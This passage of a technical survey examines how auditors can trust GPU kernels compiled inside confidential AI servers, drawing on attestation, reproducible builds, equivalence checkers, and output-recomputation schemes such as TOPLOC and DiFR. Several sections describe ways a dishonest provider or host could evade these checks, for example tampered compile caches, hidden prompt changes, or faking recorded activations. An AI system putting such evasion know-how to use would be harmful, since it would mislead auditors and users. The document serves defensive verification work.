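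The GPU's report is also of limited use alone. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes, uses the processor as the trust anchor and verifies the GPU's evidence alongside the processor's. Intel offers a service that checks the VM's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking and returns one signed token with both sets of claims. The token describes more of the machine than either report, but it adds no information about kernels.

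### Trusting a kernel without knowing its hash

An auditor can reason from the reports to the generated code in four steps:

1. The VM started from approved software, which includes the compiler.
2. Every input to the compiler was part of that software, or the software checked it against an approved value.
3. From the measurement until the GPU ran the kernels, nobody outside the VM could change the compiler, its inputs or its output, and no intruder controlled a program inside.
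4. The kernels are therefore ones that the approved compiler produces from approved inputs, although nobody knew their hashes in advance.

Unlike an inventory of files, this indirect argument covers everything the server generates, including launcher stubs, FlashInfer's output in an overlooked directory, and CUDA graphs that exist only in memory. It also needs no special support from vLLM or Triton. But it establishes only where the code came from, so if the approved compiler has a bug, the argument applies equally well to the faulty kernels it produces.

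On a typical model server, the second step is the easiest to break by accident, because operators routinely supply settings and files after the VM starts.

### Settings, caches and downloads

The clearest documented case concerns settings. Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs, which are meant to prevent even Meta from reading users' messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded configuration files containing environment variables after the hardware had taken its measurement. Someone could therefore change the variables without changing the attestation report. The audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), describes the result as a possible compromise of the VM.

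A model server with the same gap would let the host control its compilers. The host could set `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` or point PyTorch to a different cache directory without changing the attestation report. Operators can avoid this by fixing the settings in the measured image. If some settings have to vary, a measured program can accept only a short list of names and permitted values.

Compile caches are a greater risk than most settings because they contain code that is ready to run. In a confidential VM, a cache folder mounted from the host, as in Chainguard's start-up command, would let the untrusted host supply kernels and wrapper code to a measured program. Step 2 then fails completely, because the approved compiler may never have run. A shared Redis cache causes the same problem over the network.

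The simplest remedy is to start with an empty cache and compile again in each new VM. An operator who wants to keep the cache can have measured code verify the cache's signature before loading it. Encrypting the disk with a key that only the VM can obtain keeps the contents secret, but the host may still be able to restore an older copy containing kernels from a compiler that the operator has since replaced. The VM therefore also needs a current list of approved hashes.

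Similarly, if a measured program fetches a kernel from Hugging Face's Kernel Hub at start-up, the measurement covers the program but not the kernel. To check the kernel, the program has to contain its expected hash or a public key. The same applies to models if their format can carry code. Trail of Bits also found that WhatsApp's language model servers loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded.

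Even step 1 can be hard for an outsider to check. The audit also found that reviewers could not reproduce the VM image. Without reproducing it, a reviewer can confirm that a server is running the image with a certain hash, but cannot independently connect that hash to the source code.

### Can anyone change the code after the measurement?

Hardware protects the VM fairly well against outside interference. Confidential VMs block the host from writing to their memory, and a GPU in confidential mode has a protected region of memory the host cannot access. A newly compiled kernel has to travel from the VM to the GPU over a link the host can watch and manipulate. According to Gu and colleagues, software in the VM encrypts data such as kernels and places it in a shared buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches it, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory.

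Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the path that CUDA programs use protects confidentiality and integrity, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source. On the separate path that the driver uses to manage the GPU, they found that commands are encrypted but some information about them is not. A malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which could partly undermine the integrity of execution. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

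The auditor also has to trust the manufacturers. The security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. But nobody outside the vendors could verify the firmware that the reports depend on.

Inside the VM, the hardware offers much less protection. A report describes how the VM started, so it stays valid even after an intruder exploits a flaw in the server. For example, the vLLM image with a critical vulnerability would produce the same measurement before and after an attack. Gu and colleagues note that compromising the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, because the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU. An operator with an administrator login to the VM has similar power, so an auditor who does not trust the operator should approve only images without an administrator login.

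An intruder would face few obstacles at the GPU. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues explain in *WarpGuard* (2026) that NVIDIA's GPU software does not check whether the kernel it sends to the GPU is the intended one. CPUs can mark memory as non-executable, but NVIDIA GPUs cannot, so a program can write to GPU memory and then run what it wrote as code.

The WarpGuard prototype addresses part of this problem. It records each kernel launch, identifies the kernel by its contents, and checks whether that kernel and its launch settings are allowed at that point in the program. This would catch an intruder who substitutes one genuine kernel for another, which a list of approved hashes cannot do. But it does not address code injected directly into GPU memory, and it trusts the operating system, the driver and the CUDA software.

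Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a small board for robots and similar devices, using workloads that included eight TensorRT models. The verifier has to map each program's permitted paths in advance. If a server compiles a kernel at start-up, someone would have to produce that kernel's map then too.

### What can a host achieve by disturbing the timing?

Autotuning seems to break step 2 of the argument, because nobody approves the timings it uses as input. The host decides when the VM's processors run, so it may be able to distort those timings. But the host can influence only which of the measured compiler's candidates the server runs, just like a serving process that reports false times to a compiler VM.

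The host could slow the server this way, but it can already stop the server altogether, since confidential computing does not guarantee availability. The host could also cause the small changes in output that come with any kernel switch.

A faulty candidate is a more serious problem. Suppose the compiler compiles one of ten candidates incorrectly, and that candidate is normally too slow to win. Tests of the usual winner would not reveal the fault, but a host that knew about it could try to make the faulty candidate win by slowing down the other nine. An auditor who allows tuning on the server should therefore require tests of every candidate.

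The limit also depends on how the server handles errors. If a delay makes compilation time out and the server then downloads a kernel, the host can influence more than the choice among approved candidates. The server should instead use another candidate from the list or stop.

### Adding generated files to the measurement

The direct remedy is to measure the generated code as well. Intel TDX allows this because software in the VM can add its own measurements to one of the processor's runtime measurement registers, called RTMR[3]. Google documents the register for general use and does not discuss kernels, so the following procedure for a model server is a proposal:

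1. Start the VM from its measured image, with an empty cache and no connections from users.
2. Let the server compile its code and finish the warm-up.
3. Stop the server. A small measured program then hashes every file in the cache directories, writes a list of the hashes and makes the directories read-only.
4. The program adds each hash to RTMR[3].
5. Start the server again from the same files, with its settings for refusing new compilation turned on, and only then accept requests.

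The restart is necessary because the server loads its kernels during the warm-up, and the copies in memory could differ from the files on disk. Restarting makes it load the files that the program has hashed. This should not take long, because the cache is already filled. The operator also needs vLLM's compilation monitor to catch any kernels compiled later.

No program can simply write a value into the register. It can only extend it, which combines the old value R with a new hash d:

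R′ = H(R ‖ d)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every hash added and on their order. The server gives the verifier the list of hashes, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the result matches the register in the signed report, the list is complete and unchanged. The verifier's request also needs a fresh challenge to guarantee that the report is new. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system lacked this guarantee.

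With this measurement, the indirect argument depends less on its second step. If a malicious kernel gets in through a shared cache, its hash appears in the list and the verifier can reject it. The argument still depends on the third step as much as before. An intruder who already controls the VM can add the hashes of approved files and run something else. An intruder who arrives later cannot erase the earlier entries but does not need to, because new code can run from memory while the register still contains the approved values.

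According to Google's description, AMD's technology has no equivalent register. An operator could instead put a hash of the list in the report field that software in the VM can fill in, as Kettle does with its build statements. That field contains whatever the requesting program supplies at the time, whereas a register preserves earlier entries. The operator could also run a virtual TPM inside the protected environment, so the auditor need not rely on one the cloud provider manages.

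### What should the verifier compare the hashes with?

If the server loads a signed cache and does no tuning, the verifier needs only one approved value for the register. With tuning, the number of possible values grows quickly. If part of a model contains four matrix multiplications and the autotuner has ten candidate kernels for each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible combinations but only 40 different kernels. The verifier should therefore check each hash in the list against the 40 approved ones instead of predicting the register's final value. It should also check that the list contains exactly one kernel for each multiplication.

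The wrapper code is harder to handle this way. It shares a file with the source of the chosen kernels, so the file could have 10,000 versions. The server could report its tuning choices, and a verifier could then run the same compiler elsewhere with those choices fixed and compare the results. This works only if the compiler always produces the same files from the same inputs.

If customers bring their own models, nobody can prepare a list of approved kernels. The verifier could instead look up each hash in a provenance statement from a separate compiler VM. Or it could use property-based attestation, which shows that software meets a stated condition without the verifier needing to know its hash. *Attestable Audit* applies this idea to proprietary software. For a kernel, the condition might be that an approved compiler produced it from an approved model configuration. The verifier would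 have to trust whatever component checked the condition, so this is close to a signed version of the indirect argument.

Recording the hashes is useful even when the verifier has nothing to compare them with, because it commits the operator to a particular set of files. If the operator keeps the files, an auditor can examine them months later and confirm that they match the signed report.

### Apple's ban on new code

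Apple avoids the problem in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a server can run only code in a "trust cache" that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nothing can add to the trust cache while the server is running. The operating system also blocks JIT mappings, which are regions of memory where a program could write new instructions and then run them. Apple describes the effect as "preventing compilation or injection of new code at runtime".

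Apple publishes the measurements of this code in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. All the code on a server is therefore supposed to have a hash that outsiders know in advance, so an auditor does not need the indirect argument. PCC servers also have no remote shell, which closes the route through an administrator's login.

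How the rule applies to GPU code is less clear. The CPU treats a GPU kernel as data, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out for NVIDIA systems, so a compiler could generate a kernel without a JIT mapping. Apple's broader rule that all code must be in the trust cache would exclude such a kernel if the rule covers GPU code, but the announcement does not discuss GPU kernels separately.

The design suits a company that chooses the chips, models and software, and can compile for all of them before release. Even a closed system has to accept some outside input. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, has captured a topic list from Apple's security guide. The list includes settings that can change while a server is running and assets distributed through the cloud. The start-up process also has to be secure, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw in the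 software that sets up PCC servers during boot.

### What confidential AI services disclose about compilation

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the servers there use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel TDX, that PCC's requirements have not changed and that Apple will publish all the binaries. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation and that Apple and Google have developed an open-source software stack for the host. Neither announcement says whether the servers compile GPU code. If they do, the published binaries would include the compiler but not its output. Apple promised more detail in an update to its security guide later in the year.

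Some precautions in the new design would help with generated code in any case. The servers restart shared inference software after a short time, which limits how long an intruder could keep a modified kernel in memory. A separate confidential VM, isolated from outside inputs, holds the attested keys. Apple also does not rely on confidential computing alone and lets outsiders inspect the host's software too.

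At a conference that month, Apple presented four levels of security for cloud AI, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies mainly on policies. Level 1 requires "hermetic" inference environments (sealed off from outside influence) with measured boot. A server that loads an unchecked compile cache from its host would not meet that description, even if every report it produced were valid.

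Meta's published requirements for Private Processing apply however the code was produced. Meta (2025) requires that any attempt to modify the system's confidentiality guarantee either make the system shut down safely or become publicly discoverable. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last updated in October 2026, covers the attested boot process and a package loader. To meet the requirement for a kernel compiled on the server, the system would have to refuse to run code of unknown origin or record the kernel's hash where outsiders can find it.

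## Can compiled code be checked without trusting the compiler?

Attestation can trace a kernel to an approved compiler, but if that compiler has a bug or a backdoor, every hash and report will still look right. To find such a fault, an auditor has to check the compiler's output. Someone else can compile the kernel again and compare the results. The auditor can also analyse the compiled code, or recompute some of the server's answers on trusted software and see whether they agree.

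### Compiling the kernel a second time

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. To repeat the build of a GPU kernel, a checker needs the inputs listed in the sample provenance statement and the settings that the autotuner chose. With those settings, the checker only has to compile the kernel, which in principle does not require the server's type of GPU.

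A match shows that the server's file is what this compiler produces from these inputs. The comparison would expose an intruder who had replaced a cubin in a cache, or a server that had compiled a different source file than the one it recorded. It would not expose a backdoor in the compiler if both parties used the same copy, because both would get the same malicious kernel. Using a different compiler would not help, since it would normally generate different instructions and therefore a different hash. The second party could build Triton from its public source code instead of using the copy in the image, but NVIDIA distributes ptxas only as a compiled binary.

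Compiling the same source twice can produce different files even without tampering. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a user compiled the same CUDA file twice with nvcc and got object files with different checksums. The source contained a variable in an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that hides a name from other files. nvcc gave the variable an internal name containing a number that ended in 37308 the first time and 37378 the second. The user had already added the `--keep` option to stop nvcc from also putting random paths into the file. One different digit changes the hash, even if the GPU would execute the same instructions. Libraries that compile CUDA source on the server, such as FlashInfer, could have the same problem.

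Comparing NVIDIA's cubin files instead of whole object files avoids some of these mismatches. An object file contains CPU code and internal names as well as GPU code. A cubin holds only the GPU code, so two cubins may match even if the object files that contain them do not.

The forum report does not settle the matter for Triton, which calls ptxas without going through nvcc. AWS describes vLLM's compiled files as deterministic for a given configuration, but an operator should test this before treating a mismatch as a sign of tampering. The operator can compile one kernel twice in clean containers, then change the directory, the date and the machine one at a time. Some files will differ for known reasons, such as Triton's group file, which lists the locations of a kernel's other files and so changes whenever the cache directory does. A new version of Triton or ptxas can change the instructions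 themselves, so the second party needs the exact versions the server used.

If two cubins still differ, the auditor can disassemble both and compare the instructions, ignoring names and paths. It is safe to ignore only the parts of the file that cannot affect execution. A kernel's memory requirements, for instance, are stored outside its instructions but still affect how it runs.

### Validating a binary before the GPU loads it

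*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes the compiler from the trusted software. It checks the compiled binary when a program loads it and lets the GPU run only kernels that pass. Honeycomb's validator has about 12,300 lines of code, compared with about two million in AMD's compiler tools.

The validator decodes a kernel's instructions and works out which memory addresses each one could reach. One of the examples is a kernel that fills an array with a single value. It runs in 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes to the address

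base + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number).

The highest block number is 127 and the highest thread number is 255, so the last write starts 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes after the base. The validator does not have the base address in advance, so it relies on preconditions, which are limits the developer states for such values. A separate monitor checks the real values at every launch. If the array's 131,072 bytes always fit inside the memory the kernel may change, the kernel is safe for every input.

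Honeycomb puts the kernel's code in memory that kernels can read but not write, so a kernel cannot rewrite itself after it passes validation. The validator also rejects kernels that read uninitialised registers or jump to unexpected places in the code.

Mai and colleagues tested 149 kernels, the largest of which had 11,297 instructions. The slowest took about 30 milliseconds to validate, and all the kernels for training a small GPT model took 162 milliseconds in total. That would add negligible time to a model server's start-up. Kernels that look up an address in memory before using it are harder to validate, and the developer has to add run-time checks to them. The GPT training program needed 44 such checks, while an inference program for the language model BERT needed none and ran about 2 percent slower overall under Honeycomb.

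The prototype supported only one AMD card and was meant to stop programs on a shared GPU from interfering with one another. It did not check whether a kernel computed the right result, so a kernel that multiplied two matrices incorrectly would pass as long as it stayed within its own memory. An auditor could rely on this kind of validation to limit the damage a bad kernel can do to other programs, but the model's answers could still be wrong.

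### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

To check the computation itself, the auditor needs a reference, usually a simple, readable version of the kernel. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that tries to prove that an optimised kernel always gives the same result as its reference.

Volta replaces the input numbers with symbols and works through both kernels, which produces a formula for each output. It then checks whether the formulas are equal. Take softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into probabilities. For two scores x₀ and x₁, the textbook formula for the first probability is

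e^(x₀) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁)).

FlashAttention subtracts the larger score, M, from both scores to avoid very large numbers:

e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the two are equal for all scores. Testing could have shown this only for the scores tried.

Volta also looks for data races, in which one thread changes a value while another is using it and the result depends on their timing. It found races in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers. All three relied on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, which NVIDIA has since stopped guaranteeing. Such a kernel can pass every test on today's hardware and fail on the next generation.

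The table gives the total time for some of the successful proofs, on one machine.

| Optimised kernel | Reference | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication from a tutorial, six versions | The tutorial's simplest version | 121 to 129 seconds |
| FlashAttention, three versions | Attention on a single thread | 158 to 163 seconds |
| Convolution written by a language model | A simple convolution | 46 seconds |
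| Matrix multiplication written by Claude Code, three versions | A simple multiplication | 42 to 53 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication generated by TileLang, three sizes | A simpler TileLang kernel | 4 to 79 seconds |

The last row is the closest to the code a server generates, because TileLang is a compiler. But both kernels in each pair came from TileLang, so comparing them would have missed a fault that affected both equally. An auditor who distrusts a compiler needs a reference that did not come from that compiler.

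Two or three minutes per kernel is too slow for every server start but acceptable for a build job that signs a cache. Volta's limited coverage is a bigger obstacle. It needs fixed tensor sizes, but vLLM compiles code that handles any batch size, so each size would need its own proof. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which Llama's normalisation layers use, or the asynchronous copying instructions of recent NVIDIA GPUs.

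Volta also checks only the first block of threads in each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. That is reasonable for non-malicious kernels, but a malicious one could compute correctly in the first block and do something else in the rest, so an auditor looking for sabotage would have to check every block. Driscoll and colleagues note that separate machines could do this in parallel, but that it might take too much compute for very large models.

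### Checking one output for every input

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) shows how much ordinary testing can miss. The researchers examined 6,988 AI-written programs, each combining PyTorch operations with custom CUDA kernels. All had passed a standard test, which runs a program and its reference on random inputs and accepts small differences between their outputs. Using their tool, Dirigo, the researchers found that 600 were faulty.

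In one of these, the kernel was supposed to add 64 numbers but added only 32. The program then applied the activation function GELU, which returns almost zero for any strongly negative number. With the test's random inputs, both the correct sum and the half sum were strongly negative, so the mistake barely changed the output. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, well below the permitted 0.01. With other inputs, the answer would have been clearly wrong.

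Dirigo chooses one position in the output and uses a solver, a program for deciding logical formulas, to determine whether any input could make the two versions differ there. The usual test instead chooses one input and compares all the outputs. In the example, the solver compares GELU of a sum of 64 terms with GELU of a sum of 32 and finds an input for which they differ. Dirigo then runs both programs on that input to confirm the fault.

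This works quickly because an accidental fault usually affects most of the output. Of the 226 programs that computed wrong results, Dirigo caught 218 at the first position it tried. The other 374 faulty programs broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by causing data races or reading outside an array. Dirigo found 97.3 percent of all faults within two minutes.

| Result for the 6,988 programs | Number |
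|---|---|
| Faulty | 600 |
| Correct at every position checked | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Not supported | 1,872 |

A program in the second row could still be wrong at a position that Dirigo did not check. The researchers showed that 1,646 programs were correct at every position. They estimate that 58 percent of the programs in which they found no fault could be checked completely in under an hour on their workstation, but some programs would take up to seven years.

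Checking only part of the output gives good evidence against accidental faults but much weaker evidence against sabotage. Accidental faults usually affect most of the output, while an attacker can confine a fault to a few positions. One accidental fault affected only about 0.1 percent of the output, and Dirigo had to check 1,289 positions to find it.

Dirigo can already compare kernels with PyTorch operations, so the graph that Dynamo captures would be a natural reference for checking code from torch.compile. The prototype does not read Triton kernels, although Biberstein and colleagues say that it could be extended to do so. Even then, Dirigo could not check some kernels, because it requires memory addresses that do not depend on the data. vLLM's attention kernels do not meet this requirement because they look up the location of stored results in a table.

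### What happens to rounding in a proof?

Volta and Dirigo both treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Otherwise they would reject almost every optimised kernel, since most optimisations change the order of addition, which changes the rounding. As a result, neither tool can detect a kernel that rounds too much.

Volta ignores conversions between number formats, so it would treat a kernel that keeps its running total in BF16 as equivalent to one that uses FP32. Suppose each starts at 1 and adds 0.0016 a thousand times. The correct total is 2.6, but in BF16 every addition rounds back down to 1. A proof of equivalence should therefore come with a numerical test on realistic inputs.

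On NVIDIA hardware, both tools also stop at PTX, so their proofs don't cover the last step, in which ptxas turns the PTX into a cubin. The auditor can ask a second party to assemble the same PTX and compare the cubins, which would rule out a substituted file but not a bug in ptxas. On AMD hardware, Honeycomb's validator does check the final instructions, but it proves much less about them.

### Recomputing answers within a tolerance

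The remaining option is to check the server's responses instead of its code. A verifier takes a sample of the responses, runs the approved model on the same inputs using trusted software, and compares the results. This could reveal a bad kernel wherever it came from, including one that existed only in memory.

Checking a response is faster than generating it. A server produces tokens one after another, but a verifier already has the whole response and can process all its tokens at once. The speedup depends on the system. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model across a network of untrusted machines, describes checks up to 100 times as fast as generation.

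Cryptographic proofs would spare the verifier from rerunning the model, but generating them is far slower. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 986 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token response would take about 23 days.

An exact comparison works only if the server and the verifier use the same fixed, batch-invariant kernels. Otherwise, the order of addition may differ, and the verifier has to decide how much difference in the results to accept.

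*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these values. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC counts how many of the 128 exponents differ between the two runs. Where the exponents match, it also calculates the mean and median differences between the mantissas. The response fails if any of the three figures is above its threshold.

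### Choosing the threshold

The exponent count shows how to set such a threshold. Ong and colleagues first measured honest runs that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the attention kernel, and found at most 28 mismatches out of 128. They then had the provider secretly add instructions to the prompt. The lowest count was 67 for an instruction to praise tacos in every response, 74 for instructions to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, and 95 for an advertisement for vitamins. When the provider used a different model, at least 125 exponents differed.

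Any threshold from 28 to 66 perfectly separates the honest runs from the taco responses. A lower one, such as 20, would have rejected some honest runs, and a higher one, such as 70, would have accepted some of the taco responses. The researchers chose 38, which is 10 above the worst honest run and 29 below the best-disguised change. An auditor who wanted to avoid false accusations could choose a higher threshold, such as 47, which is roughly halfway between those two results.

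TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but its error rate may not be zero. The comparison between GPUs used 400 prompts. If a test gives no false alarms in 400 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that checked 100,000 responses a day would see about 750 false alarms daily.

The wide gap also depends on which changes the researchers tried. They found only a small margin between BF16 and the 8-bit format FP8, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect. A replacement kernel may be even harder to detect, because TOPLOC has to accept the different attention kernels that honest providers use. It may therefore also accept a kernel whose errors are no larger than the differences between those kernels' results.

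A dishonest provider can also pass the check by generating the text with a small model and then running the approved model over the finished text to produce the recorded values. Those values would be genuine even though the approved model did not generate the text.

### Using the random seed to check the words

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how each token was chosen. They mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the company's server from choosing the most likely tokens. Values recorded inside the model would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the step that chooses a token from the logits.

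When the temperature is above 0, a server chooses tokens partly at random. vLLM adds a random number to each token's logit and takes the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T the temperature and gᵢ the random number. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate them. More than 98 percent of tokens then match exactly.

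Token-DiFR gives the provider's token a score of 0 if it matches the one the verifier would have chosen. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two tokens' totals. Suppose the verifier's token has a total of 14.2. If the provider's token has 14.1, the score is 0.1, which rounding can easily explain. If it has 9.2, the score is 5, and the verifier has reason to be suspicious. The method caps the scores, then averages them over a batch of tokens. To set the threshold, the verifier runs the approved configuration on trusted machines and measures how high the averages go.

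The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. A figure of 1 means the scores separated honest from altered batches perfectly, and 0.5 means they did no better than guessing. The figures are based only on thresholds that would wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of honest batches.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | KV cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
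|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Large changes show up within a few hundred tokens, and smaller ones take thousands. The change in temperature went undetected here because differences between types of GPU widened the range of scores that honest providers could get. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change too.

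A related method, Activation-DiFR, does not need the seed. The provider shrinks the model's internal values to a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix it shares with the verifier, then sends those numbers with the response. Two tokens were usually enough to detect the 4-bit weights. Like TOPLOC, however, the method does not check how the provider chose the tokens. Both DiFR methods also require the verifier to have a copy of the weights, so an outside auditor can use them on a closed model only with the developer's cooperation.

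### Which software should the verifier run?

If the verifier runs the same image as the server, a faulty compiler may produce the same bad kernel on both machines, and their outputs will agree. To detect a compiler fault, the verifier should use different software, or at least start vLLM with `--enforce-eager` so that torch.compile generates no kernels.

Different software can add enough noise to hide the fault. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly on Hugging Face's software and checked it against vLLM, 1 percent of the token scores were above 2.26. When the version with 4-bit weights ran on vLLM, 1 percent were above 1.35, so an honest change of software looked worse than a drastic cut in precision. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest results, arguing that users have to decide for themselves which differences are acceptable. The same change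 of software made almost no difference with the other two models, which have about 8 billion parameters each. An operator should therefore measure the effect for each model before choosing a reference.

Fixing the server's kernels helps here as well, because a narrower range of honest results allows a lower threshold.

A high score also does not show what caused it. In November 2025, the same researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One scored close to the unmodified model, and another matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference, but an auditor who saw only the scores might have blamed the kernels.

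### Changes that affect few answers

Sampling works well against a change that affects many responses. If a fraction f of them is affected and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of picking at least one affected response is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a bad kernel spoils 10 percent of responses, checking 50 responses gives a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one spoiled response. If it spoils only one response in 100,000, checking 1,000 gives a chance of about 1 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about 300,000 checks. Even these figures assume that the verifier recognises a spoiled response when it checks one.

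Averaging makes this harder because many normal tokens can hide a few bad ones. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, made the server pick at random between the two most likely. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score failed to detect it. When they set all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect the bug. A verifier should calculate both averages, since each detects faults that the other misses and both can be calculated from the same data with almost no extra computation.

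The provider must also be unable to tell which responses the verifier will check. Anyone can test a public service at temperature 0 without knowing the seed, but a dishonest provider could run the approved configuration only for those requests. In *INTELLECT-2*, the machines record evidence for everything they generate, without knowing which batches the verifier will check. The system rewards valid work and penalizes invalid work, which makes large-scale cheating unprofitable. But an attacker who needs to alter only one answer faces a much smaller risk.

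The equivalence checkers have an advantage against a kernel that misbehaves only for a rare input, because they consider every input at once. If an attacker hides the trigger in the kernel's arithmetic, the trigger becomes part of the formula, and the solver can find an input that activates it. If the kernel instead branches on the values it receives, Volta stops with an error because it does not support such kernels, and an auditor should treat that error as a failed check.
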